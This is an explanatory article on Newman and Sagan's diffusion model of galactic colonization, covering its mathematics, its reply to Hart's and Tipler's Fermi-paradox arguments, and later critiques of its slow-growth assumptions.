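# Newman and Sagan's diffusion model of galactic colonization

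## What argument were Newman and Sagan answering?

The diffusion model of galactic colonization describes mathematically how a civilization with starships might spread from star to star. William Newman and Carl Sagan developed it in the late 1970s to explain why no extraterrestrial civilization has settled the Earth. In diffusion, particles wander at random, so a drop of ink in still water spreads much more slowly than its particles move. Biologists had already used the same mathematics for animals entering new territory, such as the muskrats that spread across central Europe after 1905. *Galactic Civilizations* (Newman and Sagan 1978) applied it to colonies in space. Sagan was an astronomer at Cornell University and a prominent advocate of searching for signals from other civilizations. Newman worked with him at Cornell's Laboratory for Planetary Studies before moving to the Institute for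 Advanced Study in Princeton.

Newman and Sagan took up the puzzle of why nobody has found good evidence of an alien visit, let alone a colony. The Galaxy is roughly 10 billion years old, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in about a million years. A civilization that set out a few hundred million years ago has therefore had time to cross it many times over.

Most people know this argument as the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) draws on letters from the three surviving members of the lunch party. One remembered Fermi doubting that interstellar travel was possible or worth the effort, but none remembered him doubting that other civilizations existed. In 1975, the astrophysicist Michael Hart became the first to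 argue in print that because no other civilization is here, none exists, and Newman and Sagan were answering him.

### Hart's argument

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began with an observation he called Fact A: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." He allowed that visitors might have come in the past, so long as none stayed. He reasoned that if other intelligent beings had arisen in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonized it, as humans have colonized the Earth. Since they are not here, he inferred that they do not exist. He knew this argument was incomplete, because Fact A might have other explanations, and he spent most of the paper trying to eliminate them.

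The first alternative is that interstellar travel is too difficult. Hart's answer assumed ships moving at 10 percent of the speed of light, which would take 88 years to reach Sirius. The travellers might spend the journey in suspended animation, belong to a species that lives for thousands of years, or raise children on board so that a later generation arrives. He did not think the energy needed was prohibitive either. He calculated that a ship powered by hydrogen fusion, turning a third of the released energy into motion, would need about nine times its own weight in fuel to speed up and then stop at its destination.

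Hart then considered whether colonists might be on their way but not have had time to arrive. He imagined humans sending expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years of the Sun. Those colonies send out expeditions of their own, and so on. With no pause between voyages, the frontier moves outward at a tenth of light speed and passes through most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years. If each colony pauses for about as long as a voyage lasts, the time roughly doubles. Hart rounded this up to 2 million years. The Galaxy is about 5,000 times as old. If others exist but are still on the way, then the first starfaring species took about 5,000 of these 2-million-year intervals to appear, and humans appeared less than one interval later. Hart thought this too great a coincidence to believe.

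The remaining possibility is that extraterrestrials could have come but chose not to. They might prefer contemplation, destroy themselves in nuclear wars, or keep the Earth as a nature reserve. Hart made the same objection to every explanation of this type. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet of Vega had no interest in space travel in 600,000 BC. Their descendants a thousand years later might feel differently, and even if they never did, their indifference would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. A social explanation of Fact A has to hold for every civilization, at every stage after it learns to build starships, because a single exception could settle the Galaxy.

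Hart used the same reasoning against the idea that visitors came and left. If they came recently, something must have delayed them until just before humans developed space travel. If they came 50 million years ago, something must have kept everyone else from settling here since. He concluded that humans are probably the first civilization in the Galaxy, and that an extensive search for radio messages is "probably a waste of time and money."

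The demand for a universal explanation is harder to meet the more civilizations there are supposed to be, which made it especially awkward for Sagan. Newman and Sagan quoted the conventional estimate of a million civilizations in the Galaxy at any one time. With that many, even if most civilizations were reluctant to colonize, there would be a great many exceptions.

### Tipler's machines

In 1980, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument by replacing the settlers with machines. *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (Tipler, 1981), the Catalan translation of his 1980 paper, argues that the cheapest way to explore the Galaxy is to send out a self-replicating probe. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that such a machine is possible in principle. On arrival, the probe would mine asteroids and comets, which Tipler expected to find around nearly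 every star, and use the material to build more probes and the rockets to carry them to further stars. Each copy would do the same at its own destination. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2020) credits Ronald Bracewell with an early rigorous discussion of contact through interstellar probes, in 1960, and names Robert Freitas alongside Tipler as having added self-replication in 1980.

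Tipler calculated how long probes would take to reach the whole Galaxy at two speeds. With the chemical rockets of his day, a probe could leave the solar system at about 90 kilometres per second, or 0.03% of the speed of light. Each trip to a neighbouring star would take tens of thousands of years, and the probes would reach the whole Galaxy in about 300 million years. If better rockets travelled at 5% of the speed of light between stars five light years apart, each trip would take 100 years. Allowing another 100 years for each probe to copy itself and its rocket, he calculated that they would reach the whole Galaxy in 4 million years.

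The machines also weakened two possible replies to Hart, that colonization would cost too much and that civilizations might not last long enough. Tipler estimated that the whole programme would cost about 3 billion dollars, a tenth of what the Apollo programme had cost, because the home civilization would pay only for the first few probes. *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (Tipler, 1981) brought the case to the readers of *Physics Today*. When Preuss and Bolin, in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, and other readers wrote in, some to applaud and many to object, Tipler gave a range of 3 billion to 30 billion dollars per probe, depending on the launch site. In answer to the second reply, he pointed out that the probes would carry on after the civilization that launched them had died.

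Gray recounts that Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler's argument in 1981 when he removed NASA's search for extraterrestrial signals from the following year's budget.

### The speed of ships and the speed of the front

Hart's and Tipler's arguments both depended on colonization filling the Galaxy quickly. Newman and Sagan disputed that premise, accusing Hart of "a fatal confusion" between the speed of a spacecraft and the speed of a colonization front, the moving boundary between settled and unsettled star systems. After a ship reaches a new star, the front cannot advance until the colony there can launch another ship, which may take a few thousand people on an empty planet a very long time.

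They illustrated this with a chain of colonies on Earth. The Phoenicians, from present-day Lebanon, settled Carthage, in present-day Tunisia. The Carthaginians settled seaports in Iberia, the Iberians reached America, and the United States now explores the solar system. One could therefore call American space exploration a Phoenician venture of the fifth order. Each new colony took centuries or millennia to gather the resources for its own expeditions. Meanwhile its parent declined, and Lebanon, Tunisia and Spain were not spacefaring nations when the two wrote.

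Tradition dates the founding of Carthage to 814 BC, and Florida lies about 10,000 kilometres from the Lebanese coast. Over nearly 2,800 years, then, the chain advanced by roughly four kilometres a year or less, a distance a sailing ship can cover in about an hour. The analogy is limited, because settlers who arrive by starship already know how to build one, while Carthage's daughter colonies had to wait for other people's inventions. But the settlers would still need the workforce and industry to build another starship.

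The effect of the pause is a matter of simple arithmetic. If colonies lie a distance $d$ apart, ships travel at speed $s$, and each colony waits a time $T$ before launching, then the front speed is

$$v = \frac{d}{d/s + T}$$

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use the same relation for the simplest case of their model. The table applies it to ships moving at a tenth of light speed between colonies 10 light years apart, so each voyage lasts 100 years. The total distance is the 65,000 light years that Hart's figures imply.

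| Pause at each colony | Front speed, as a fraction of light speed | Time to advance 65,000 light years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 650,000 years |
| 100 years | 0.05 | 1.3 million years |
| 10,000 years | 0.001 | 66 million years |
| 1 million years | 0.00001 | 6.5 billion years |

The top two rows are Hart's cases. The charge of confusion is not quite fair to him, because he did allow for a pause, but he assumed it would be about as long as a voyage. Tipler assumed the same for his machines, which only need to build a copy, not raise a population. Hart and Tipler disagree with Newman and Sagan mainly about how long the pause lasts. If it lasts 10,000 years, faster ships hardly help, since even travel at the speed of light would shorten the 66 million years by less than a million. Newman and Sagan remarked that faster-than-light travel would not significantly alter their analysis.

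Newman and Sagan also needed a reason to expect a much longer pause than earlier simulations had used. Eric Jones, a scientist at Los Alamos, had already included a waiting time in his computer simulations of colonization in 1976 and 1978. By Newman and Sagan's account, he found it very difficult to make the front move at less than about a tenth of the speed of the ships, and at that rate colonists would still fill the Galaxy in some 10 million years.

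### Why colonies might grow slowly

They looked for the reason in population growth. The growth rate, written γ, is births minus deaths per year as a fraction of the population, when the population has room to grow. A colony of 10,000 people that grows by 1 percent a year reaches a billion in about 1,150 years. At a hundredth of that rate, it takes 115,000 years. Each world also has a carrying capacity, the largest population it can support, and growth slows to zero as the population approaches it.

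Hart had demanded an explanation that holds for every civilization, and Newman and Sagan thought that carrying capacity provided one. They took the argument from the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner. If the human population kept growing at 2 percent a year and sent its surplus to other planets, within 500 years it would fill every habitable planet out to 50 parsecs to the Earth's present density. (A parsec is 3.26 light years, about the average distance between neighbouring stars in Newman and Sagan's calculations.) After that, even a frontier moving at the speed of light could not reach new planets fast enough, because the volume inside it grows only as the cube of time while the population grows exponentially. Growth would have to slow, whatever the colonists' biology, customs or wishes. Every civilization that lasts must therefore learn to keep its growth rate close to zero, and Newman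 and Sagan expected a society to have learned this before it sent out colonists.

This is a better candidate than the contemplative Vegans, because it rests on arithmetic and does not require all civilizations to share a temperament. But the arithmetic applies only to full worlds. Settlers on an empty planet could still have large families, so Newman and Sagan had to assume that they would keep the habits formed on their home world. They also suggested, more tentatively, that people who had abolished ageing might be unwilling to risk travelling by starship, or that some very old civilization might forbid the settlement of inhabited planets. These suggestions are much more vulnerable to Hart's objection.

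### The reply in print

The model first appeared in December 1978 in a report from Cornell's Center for Radiophysics and Space Research. Tipler's first paper reached the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society*, where Hart had published, nearly a year later, in November 1979, so Newman and Sagan designed the model for living colonists, not machines. Their journal article followed in *Icarus* in 1981. By then Tipler was arguing his case in a series of papers, and in 1983 Sagan and Newman published a separate reply to him. According to Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, Sagan and Newman defended their choice of growth rates and argued that self-replicating probes would be too dangerous for anyone to build.

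Newman and Sagan found no persuasive evidence of past or present visits, and at least to that extent they accepted Fact A, but they rejected the inference from it. Their 1978 report opens with Plutarch's story of Alexander the Great, who wept on hearing that there were infinitely many worlds because he had not yet conquered one. They similarly concluded that spacefaring civilizations may be common, and some may rule tens or even hundreds of thousands of planets, but the Galaxy contains so many worlds that a slowly growing civilization will probably stop colonizing long before it reaches any particular one, including the Earth.

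## How does the model work, and what does it predict?

Newman and Sagan combined population growth on each world with migration between worlds, both of which biologists describe with standard equations. Together, the two processes produce a colonization front that advances at a constant rate. Growth alone would not carry the population to new worlds, and random migration alone has no definite speed.

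### Growth on one world

A population with plenty of room grows exponentially. To make it level off at the carrying capacity, one multiplies the growth by the fraction of room still left. If $n$ is the population and $n_s$ the carrying capacity (the s stands for saturation), then

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \gamma n\left(1 - \frac{n}{n_s}\right)$$

This is the logistic law. While $n$ is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As $n$ approaches $n_s$ the bracket shrinks to zero. Plotted against time, the population follows an S-shaped curve:

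$$n(t) = \frac{n_s}{1 + (n_s/n_0 - 1)\,e^{-\gamma t}}$$

where $n_0$ is the number of settlers.

### Migration as a random walk

For migration they began with the textbook example of a drunkard on a street of lampposts. The posts stand a distance $d$ apart. After each interval τ he staggers to the next post, and he is equally likely to go left or right. His chance of being at post $j$ after the next step is therefore the average of his present chances of being at the two neighbouring posts:

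$$p_j(t+\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_{j-1}(t) + p_{j+1}(t)\right]$$

If the steps are short and frequent compared with the distances and times of interest, this rule turns into the diffusion equation,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = D\,\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x^2}, \qquad D = \frac{d^2}{2\tau}$$

For a large crowd of drunkards, the probability $p$ becomes a population density ρ. The diffusion coefficient $D$ measures how quickly the crowd spreads. In space there are three dimensions instead of one, and the emigration rate ψ, the fraction of a world's population that leaves for another star system each year, takes the place of $1/\tau$. This gives

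$$D = \frac{\psi d^2}{6}$$

where $d$ is now the distance between colonizable worlds.

Plain diffusion has no definite front speed. The average squared distance from the start grows as $2Dt$, so the colonists take four times as long to spread twice as far, and their outward speed keeps falling. The population also has no edge, because its density follows a bell curve that never reaches zero. According to the equation, a tiny fraction of the colonists is on the far side of the Galaxy the instant the first ones leave home.

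### Crowded worlds send out more people

Newman and Sagan dealt with the missing edge by using density-dependent diffusion, in which crowded places send out a larger share of their people than sparse ones. They replaced the constant $D$ with

$$D(\rho) = D\left(\frac{\rho}{\rho_s}\right)^N$$

where $\rho_s$ is the density at which every world is full. With $N = 0$ this is plain diffusion. With $N = 1$, a world that is half full sends out people at half the rate per head of a full one, and with $N = 2$ at a quarter of the rate. They thought a crowded world more likely to mount an expedition, even though emigration could do little to relieve the crowding. Where the density falls to zero, so does the diffusion. People can no longer leak ahead of the front, and the settled region acquires a sharp edge.

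Adding logistic growth gives the full model, here in one dimension:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = \gamma\rho\left(1 - \frac{\rho}{\rho_s}\right) + \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left[D\left(\frac{\rho}{\rho_s}\right)^N \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial x}\right]$$

The first term on the right represents worlds filling up, and the second represents people moving outward. Newman and Sagan solved the equation on a computer, starting with full worlds on one side of a line and empty ones on the other. The solution settled into a travelling wave, a front that keeps its shape and moves at a steady speed. A sphere of colonies behaves the same way once it is large.

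The form of the speed follows from units. $D$ is an area per year and γ is a rate per year, and the only way to combine them into a speed is to take the square root of their product. So

$$v = k\sqrt{D\gamma}$$

where $k$ is a pure number that depends on $N$.

For $N = 0$, $k$ is 2, as Ronald Fisher and, separately, Andrei Kolmogorov and two colleagues found in 1937 while studying how an advantageous gene spreads. Far ahead of the front, where the population is sparse, one can ignore the carrying capacity and suppose that density falls with distance as $e^{-bx}$. The equation then gives $v = \gamma/b + Db$. The lowest speed this allows is $2\sqrt{D\gamma}$, and a population that starts with a definite boundary settles to that speed.

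For $N = 1$ the computer gave about 0.70, which led Newman and Sagan to an exact solution. Measuring distance in units of $\sqrt{D/\gamma}$, they found that the density behind the edge $x_c$ is

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho_s} = 1 - e^{(x - x_c)/\sqrt{2}}$$

and zero beyond it. This profile satisfies the equation only if $k$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. For $N = 2$ they had only the computer's figure, about 0.45.

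Newman and Sagan could not prove that other starting conditions would lead to the same front, but mathematicians have since done so. *A Variational Principle for the Asymptotic Speed of Fronts* cites a proof by Aronson and Weinberger that disturbances in equations of this kind spread at the lowest speed a travelling wave can have, and that the slowest wave has a sharp edge. Stokes, Rogers and James (2024), in *Speed and shape of population fronts with density-dependent diffusion*, confirmed the value of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and gave a method for finding a lower bound on $k$ in other cases. For $N = 2$ the bound is 0.46, so the computed figure was slightly low.

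Stokes and colleagues also let sparsely populated places send out a few people. Adding a constant background equal to a tenth of the density-dependent part at full density raised $k$ from 0.71 to 0.85, so the speed does not depend on settlers all staying home until their world fills up.

### Why only the frontier feeds the expansion

The net flow of people in the model is the diffusion coefficient multiplied by the slope of the population density. Deep inside the settled region every world is full, so the slope is zero. People still move between worlds there, but as many arrive as leave. Migration carries more people outward than inward only near the edge, where the density drops from full to empty.

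Newman and Sagan thought their front moved so much more slowly than the one in Eric Jones's simulations because their supply of colonists grew more slowly. In Jones's model, as they understood it, every full world sends out colonists, so the supply grows in proportion to the total population. The population therefore grows exponentially, and the front accelerates. In Newman and Sagan's model, the supply grows only in proportion to the surface area of the settled sphere, so the radius grows at a constant rate and the population grows as the cube of time.

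Newman and Sagan also gave economic reasons for expecting colonists to come from the edge of the settled region. The central worlds would need nearly all their resources for their own upkeep, and their ships would have further to go. Designers at the time estimated that an orbiting habitat for 10,000 people would cost well over 100 billion dollars, when the world's yearly output was about 10 trillion. A habitat that could cross interstellar space would cost far more. But in the equation itself, the interior contributes nothing because people move at random, so those leaving full worlds are as likely to head inward as outward, and their movements cancel out. This would not happen if colonists deliberately aimed for empty worlds.

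### The speed of the front

In their 1978 example Newman and Sagan used a growth rate of 10⁻⁴ (0.01 percent) per year and an emigration rate of 10⁻⁸ per year. The second figure corresponds to a world of 10 billion people sending out one ship of 10,000 colonists every century. They took the squared distance between colonizable worlds as 10 square parsecs, which puts the worlds about 3.2 parsecs apart, and they set $k$ to 1. Then

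$$D = \frac{10^{-8} \times 10}{6} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{square parsecs per year}$$

$$v = \sqrt{1.7 \times 10^{-8} \times 10^{-4}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{parsecs per year}$$

The model predicts that the front advances at about 1.3 kilometres per second, or four millionths of the speed of light. Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system about 13 times as fast. At the predicted speed, the front would take about 15 billion years to advance the 65,000 light years implied by Hart's figures. The calculation does not include the speed of the ships.

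### How long the nearest civilization must last

The front does not have to cross the Galaxy to reach Earth. It only has to come from the nearest civilization, and how far away that is depends on how many there are. Newman and Sagan assumed that new civilizations appear at a rate $f$ of 0.1 per year, a figure they called "no more than a semi-informed guess". If each lasts $L$ years, then $fL$ of them exist at any time. They took the Galaxy to hold 250 billion stars, one to each cubic parsec, so its volume $V$ is 250 billion cubic parsecs. Each civilization has a share of $V/fL$, and the distance to the nearest one is roughly the cube root of that:

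$$R = \left(\frac{V}{fL}\right)^{1/3}$$

The critical lifetime, $L_c$, is how long the nearest civilization must keep colonizing for its front to reach Earth. It is the lifetime for which $vL_c = R$, which gives

$$L_c = \left(\frac{V}{f}\right)^{1/4} v^{-3/4} \approx 33\ \text{million years}$$

A longer lifetime gives the colonization front more time to travel. It also means there are more civilizations, so the nearest one is closer. At the critical lifetime, the Galaxy contains 3.3 million civilizations, and the nearest is about 42 parsecs away.

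The 1978 report gives the same 33 million years but puts the nearest civilization 64 parsecs away. That distance does not follow from the report's inputs. It is close to the 63 parsecs expected for a million civilizations, but the report elsewhere gives 25 parsecs for that number. The report also says the colonists settle more than 200,000 planetary systems on the way, but with worlds 3.2 parsecs apart, a sphere 42 parsecs in radius contains only about 10,000.

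A density of one star per cubic parsec is also too high for the Sun's neighbourhood, where Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use a measured value of about 0.08. At that density, the civilizations would be farther apart, and the critical lifetime would rise to about 62 million years.

Newman and Sagan called the dependence of their results on the inputs "entrancingly weak". The critical lifetime varies as the −3/8 power of the growth rate, the emigration rate and the squared spacing of worlds, and as the −1/4 power of the rate at which civilizations appear. A tenfold increase in the growth rate shortens the critical lifetime by a factor of only 2.4. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

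| Changed input | Critical lifetime |
|---|---|
| None | 33 million years |
| Growth rate of 10⁻² per year | 5.8 million years |
| Growth rate of 10⁻⁶ per year | 185 million years |
| Emigration rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year | 690,000 years |
| Worlds 10 parsecs apart | 14 million years |
| 10 new civilizations per year | 10 million years |
| $k$ = 2 (plain diffusion) | 20 million years |
| $k$ = 0.45 ($N$ = 2) | 60 million years |

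The choice of $N$ matters little. The emigration rate matters much more because, although the predictions depend on it only weakly, nobody knows it to within a factor of 10,000. The value in the table is Newman and Sagan's estimate for the European settlement of North America in the eighteenth century, and it is 30,000 times the rate in their example. Oddly, the front moves faster when worlds are further apart, because the emigration rate stays fixed while each journey covers more ground.

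The model also predicts how often expanding civilizations meet. A civilization that colonizes for $L$ years reaches a radius of $vL$, and the chance that it touches a neighbour is roughly $(L/L_c)^4$. If civilizations last 10 million years, a million exist at once and about 9,000 would be in contact with another. If they last a million years, 100,000 exist at once and probably none would be in contact. Newman and Sagan concluded that a species that outgrows war early enough will never have to fight another civilization.

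### Zero population growth

Newman and Sagan also considered zero population growth (ZPG), in which the civilization's total population, including its colonies, stays constant. The equation then has no growth term, only density-dependent diffusion. The same equation describes water seeping through soil and the pulse of heat just after a nuclear explosion. As a fixed amount of heat spreads through more air, the temperature drops and the pulse slows down. Similarly, a fixed population thins out as it spreads, so emigration falls and expansion slows.

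A rough calculation shows how severe this is. Suppose the population of one full world spreads through a sphere of radius $R$. Its density falls to about $(d/R)^3$ of the full value. With $N = 2$, which Newman and Sagan used here, the diffusion coefficient falls by the square of that, $(d/R)^6$. Diffusing a distance $R$ takes roughly $R^2$ divided by the diffusion coefficient, so

$$t \approx \frac{R^8}{D\,d^6}$$

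Going twice as far takes 256 times as long. Setting $R$ equal to the distance to the nearest civilization and $t$ equal to its lifetime gives

$$L_c \approx \left(\frac{V}{f}\right)^{8/11}\left(D\,d^6\right)^{-3/11}$$

Newman and Sagan's answer was 13 billion years, about the age of the universe. Setting $D = \psi d^2$ gives this figure, and including the factor of 1/6 from the earlier example raises it to about 20 billion.

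The 13-billion-year figure makes the ZPG front look faster than it is, because it applies to a short distance. If civilizations lasted that long and kept appearing at 0.1 per year, the Galaxy would hold 1.3 billion of them and the nearest would be only 5.8 parsecs away, less than two steps between worlds. A ZPG civilization would need more than 10¹⁷ years to cover the 42 parsecs of the earlier example. If strict ZPG is universal, it easily explains why no other civilization has reached us.

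The results for the two cases are reasonably consistent. In the growth model, the critical lifetime rises as the growth rate falls. It reaches about 4 billion years when the population grows only about 2.7-fold over the civilization's lifetime.

### The gaps between worlds

The diffusion equation treats population as a continuous fluid, but colonists live on separate worlds with empty space between them. The approximation is reasonable if the front is wide enough to take in many worlds at once. Its width is roughly

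$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{\gamma}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.7 \times 10^{-8}}{10^{-4}}} \approx 0.013\ \text{parsecs}$$

The worlds are about 3.2 parsecs apart. According to the equation, population density drops from full to almost nothing within a small fraction of that distance, in the space between stars, where nobody can live.

At 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ parsecs per year, the front takes about 2.4 million years to travel from one world to the next. In that time, a fully populated world sending out one ship a century would launch about 24,000 ships, yet in the version of the model with a sharp-edged front, the neighbouring world stays empty until the front arrives. In reality, the first successful ship would found a colony that could fill its planet in a few hundred thousand years at most, so calculating the spread one world at a time gives a much faster front.

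For the front to be wider than the gap between worlds, the emigration rate would have to be more than six times the growth rate. In the 1978 example, the emigration rate is 10,000 times smaller than the growth rate. The approximation works better for muskrats, which move to new territory about once a generation and so spread and multiply at comparable rates. Newman and Sagan said that their equations describe colonization only "in the mean", but the front contains no worlds to average over.

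Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues give the critical lifetime in the 1981 *Icarus* article as about 3 million years, down from 33 million in the 1978 report. If the other inputs stayed the same, the front would have to move about 24 times as fast, at roughly 30 kilometres per second. Allowing for the gaps between worlds would change the result in this direction.

Later accounts of the 1981 article often quote the time to colonize the whole Galaxy instead of the critical lifetime, which is much shorter. The astronomer Frank Drake summarized the colonization time as of the order of the Galaxy's age. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) gives about 10 billion years for the ZPG case and about 100 million for civilizations that keep growing substantially. A front moving at 30 kilometres per second would cover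 65,000 light years in roughly 640 million years, less than a tenth of the age of the Galaxy.

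## Does the slow front depend on the assumptions?

The front is slow mainly because Newman and Sagan assumed that people multiply slowly even on a nearly empty world. They also assumed that few people emigrate and that civilizations stop colonizing fairly early, and in 1983 they added the assumption that nobody would build self-replicating probes. Critics have challenged all these assumptions.

### Growth on full and empty worlds

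The case for slow growth rests on von Hoerner's argument that no frontier can keep up with an exponentially growing population. Suppose a population grows at a rate γ and every settled world is already full. The settled volume must then grow at the same rate. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius $R$, the radius has to grow at a third of that rate, so the front must move at

$$v = \frac{\gamma R}{3}$$

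With growth of 2 percent a year, the required speed reaches the speed of light at a radius of 150 light years (46 parsecs), close to von Hoerner's figure of 50 parsecs. Growth of 0.01 percent a year moves this limit out to 30,000 light years, or to 3,000 if the front can move at only a tenth of light speed. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) repeats the calculation with forecasts of human population growth in 2100, which range from a slight decline to 2 percent a year. Humanity would reach the limit in about 2500 under the highest forecasts and never under the lowest.

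Von Hoerner's argument shows that the total population of a large civilization must eventually grow slowly. Newman and Sagan drew the stronger conclusion that γ itself cannot be much more than 0.01 percent a year. But the logistic law stops growth on full worlds whatever γ is, so a civilization can stay within von Hoerner's limit while the populations of its newest colonies double every few decades.

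Newman and Sagan expected settlers to limit their population growth because they reasoned that a fast-growing society would spend everything on feeding itself and never develop starships, so any society that did develop them must have practised zero population growth for a long time. If the voyage took several generations, the passengers would also have to keep their numbers constant.

Human history provides little evidence that such habits survive a change of circumstances. Newman and Sagan put human population growth at about 0.06 percent a year in the centuries before 1750 and at 1 to 2 percent in their own time. The population of Britain's North American colonies doubled roughly every 25 years in the eighteenth century, partly through immigration, while Britain's grew much more slowly. A colony growing at 0.01 percent a year would have to maintain its founders' restraint for more than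 100,000 years while most of its planet was still empty.

Wright and colleagues add that a civilization can spread quickly even if each of its worlds grows slowly, because the number of settlements can rise while each one stays small. They compare this to the first humans leaving Africa, when the number of tribes could increase as long as there was empty land ahead, whether or not any single tribe was growing. In *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* (Nautilus, 2020), Jason Wright described the equivalent in space as a rapidly expanding network of small, sustainable settlements.

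### Jones's simulations

Eric Jones's results show what happens when colonies grow quickly. He used Monte Carlo simulations, which follow individual colonies and decide uncertain events at random. As in Newman and Sagan's model, population growth drove the expansion, and only well-populated worlds sent out ships. According to Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, the front in his 1978 simulation moved at 6 percent of the ships' speed, and he reached similar conclusions in 1981 with a wider range of growth assumptions. Jones had accepted in 1976 that a species could slow its expansion at least tenfold by restricting its population. But *Estimates of expansion time scales*, a Los Alamos conference paper on such simulations, reports that the expansion slows or halts only under extreme assumptions about growth, emigration or the range of ships.

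Newman and Sagan object that Jones's front would have to accelerate indefinitely. This cannot be right if ships travel at a fixed speed, because the front cannot move faster than the ships. Worlds deep in the interior cannot speed the front up much either, because worlds closer to the edge will usually reach the next empty planet first.

The two models in fact agree fairly well when they use similar inputs. Newman and Sagan's equation gives a speed close to Jones's if one raises the growth rate to 1 percent a year and uses their estimate of emigration to eighteenth-century North America, 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year:

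$$v = \sqrt{\frac{3 \times 10^{-4} \times 10}{6} \times 10^{-2}} \approx 0.0022\ \text{parsecs per year}$$

This speed is 0.7 percent of the speed of light, or 7 percent of the speed of a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast people multiply and how many of them leave.

### A world-by-world estimate

A simple illustrative calculation avoids the diffusion equation's trouble with the gaps between worlds. Suppose 10,000 settlers land on an empty planet and launch no ships until their population reaches 10 billion. They then send a ship at a tenth of light speed to another empty world 3.2 parsecs (10.4 light years) away, where the process starts again. The population has to grow a millionfold, which takes $\ln(10^6)/\gamma$, or $13.8/\gamma$, years. The voyage takes another 104 years.

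| Growth rate per year | Time to fill a world | Front speed, as a share of ship speed | Time to cross 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,400 years | 7% | 14 million years |
| 0.06% (humanity before 1750) | 23,000 years | 0.45% | 220 million years |
| 0.01% (Newman and Sagan's example) | 138,000 years | 0.075% | 1.3 billion years |
| 0.001% | 1.4 million years | 0.0075% | 13 billion years |

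Even at Newman and Sagan's growth rate, colonists would cross the Galaxy in about an eighth of its age. For the crossing to take 10 billion years, growth would have to fall to about 0.0013 percent a year, a rate at which a population takes more than 50,000 years to double.

The other inputs matter much less. If each expedition carried a million settlers instead of 10,000, filling a world would take a third less time. If a full world sent out a ship only once in 10,000 years, the front would slow by about 7 percent in the 0.01 percent case. In the diffusion equation, by contrast, cutting emigration a hundredfold slows the front tenfold. The frequency of ships matters less because a single ship is enough to found a colony, which then grows through births rather than further arrivals.

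At 0.01 percent growth, the front in this estimate moves at about 23 kilometres per second, about 18 times as fast as in the 1978 calculation. The critical lifetime falls from 33 million years to just under 4 million, close to the 3 million years in the 1981 article. Slow growth can therefore explain why a civilization that colonized for only a million years has not reached Earth, but not why one that kept colonizing is absent.

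### Why anyone would leave

Newman and Sagan based their emigration rate on a guess about what a civilization could afford. They thought very high rates would be "stupifyingly expensive" and very low ones could not relieve crowding even briefly. For comparison, they described how a Chinese emperor in the third century BC sent several thousand young men and women into the Pacific to search for the islands of the immortals. The expedition never returned, and the emperor complained bitterly about the cost. They based the low rate in their example on launching one orbiting habitat a century, which they thought would be very difficult for humanity in the next few centuries.

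Drake (1985) argued against interstellar colonization altogether because of the energy it requires. Accelerating a kilogram to a tenth of light speed takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ joules, roughly 7 million times as much as moving it from the Earth's surface to an orbit as distant as the Moon's. Braking at the destination raises the ratio to about 100 million. A single colony ship would use more energy than the United States would produce in 1,000 years. Sunlight could support some 10²² people in habitats around the Sun. Drake concluded that a civilization in need of living space would build habitats around its own star, and that if it did try a few interstellar missions, it would abandon them as humanity abandoned the Concorde and the Moon landings.

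This is a good argument against emigration as a cure for overcrowding. But a civilization that took Drake's advice and filled its own system with habitats would have ample energy for starships. The Sun emits the energy Drake's ship needs, including for braking, in about a five-thousandth of a second. Tipler also disputed Drake's costs in his 1982 reply to Preuss and Bolin and other readers of *Physics Today*. He estimated that a 1,000-ton probe propelled by nuclear explosions could travel at a tenth of light speed for 100 trillion dollars at the fuel prices of the day, and perhaps 100 billion after four more centuries of falling prices.

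More importantly, Wright and colleagues see no reason to assume, as Newman and Sagan did, that emigration depends on crowding. Passengers hoping to escape a crowd would usually spend the rest of their lives aboard a ship. Wright and colleagues point out that European colonization of the Americas and Australia began with small groups who left for various social and political reasons once ships could make the journey, not because Europe had run out of space or food. If people leave on starships for similar reasons, a colony need not fill its planet before sending one, and the pause could be much shorter than in the table.

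### Why colonizing might stop early

Because the critical lifetime is millions of years, the model's answer to Hart also depends on how long a civilization keeps founding colonies. Newman and Sagan gave reasons for expecting colonization to stop. Many researchers at the time thought only a tiny fraction of civilizations survive beyond 100,000 to 10 million years, and those that do might change so much that they lose interest in new territory. Newman and Sagan also believed that few stars near the Sun had habitable planets much older than the Earth, so nearby civilizations would not have had much of a head start.

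The last of these reasons now looks weaker. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) cites an estimate that three-quarters of the stars in the part of the Galaxy most suitable for complex life are older than the Sun, and that the average star there is about a billion years older. A billion years is many times the critical lifetime.

By 1983 Sagan and Newman were also arguing that a warlike civilization would destroy itself soon after inventing weapons capable of doing so, and that the civilizations that survived would have learned to live peacefully with others. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, quotes their conclusion that the longest-lived societies are "precisely those least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism." But settling an empty planet requires no aggression, so a peaceful society could still expand.

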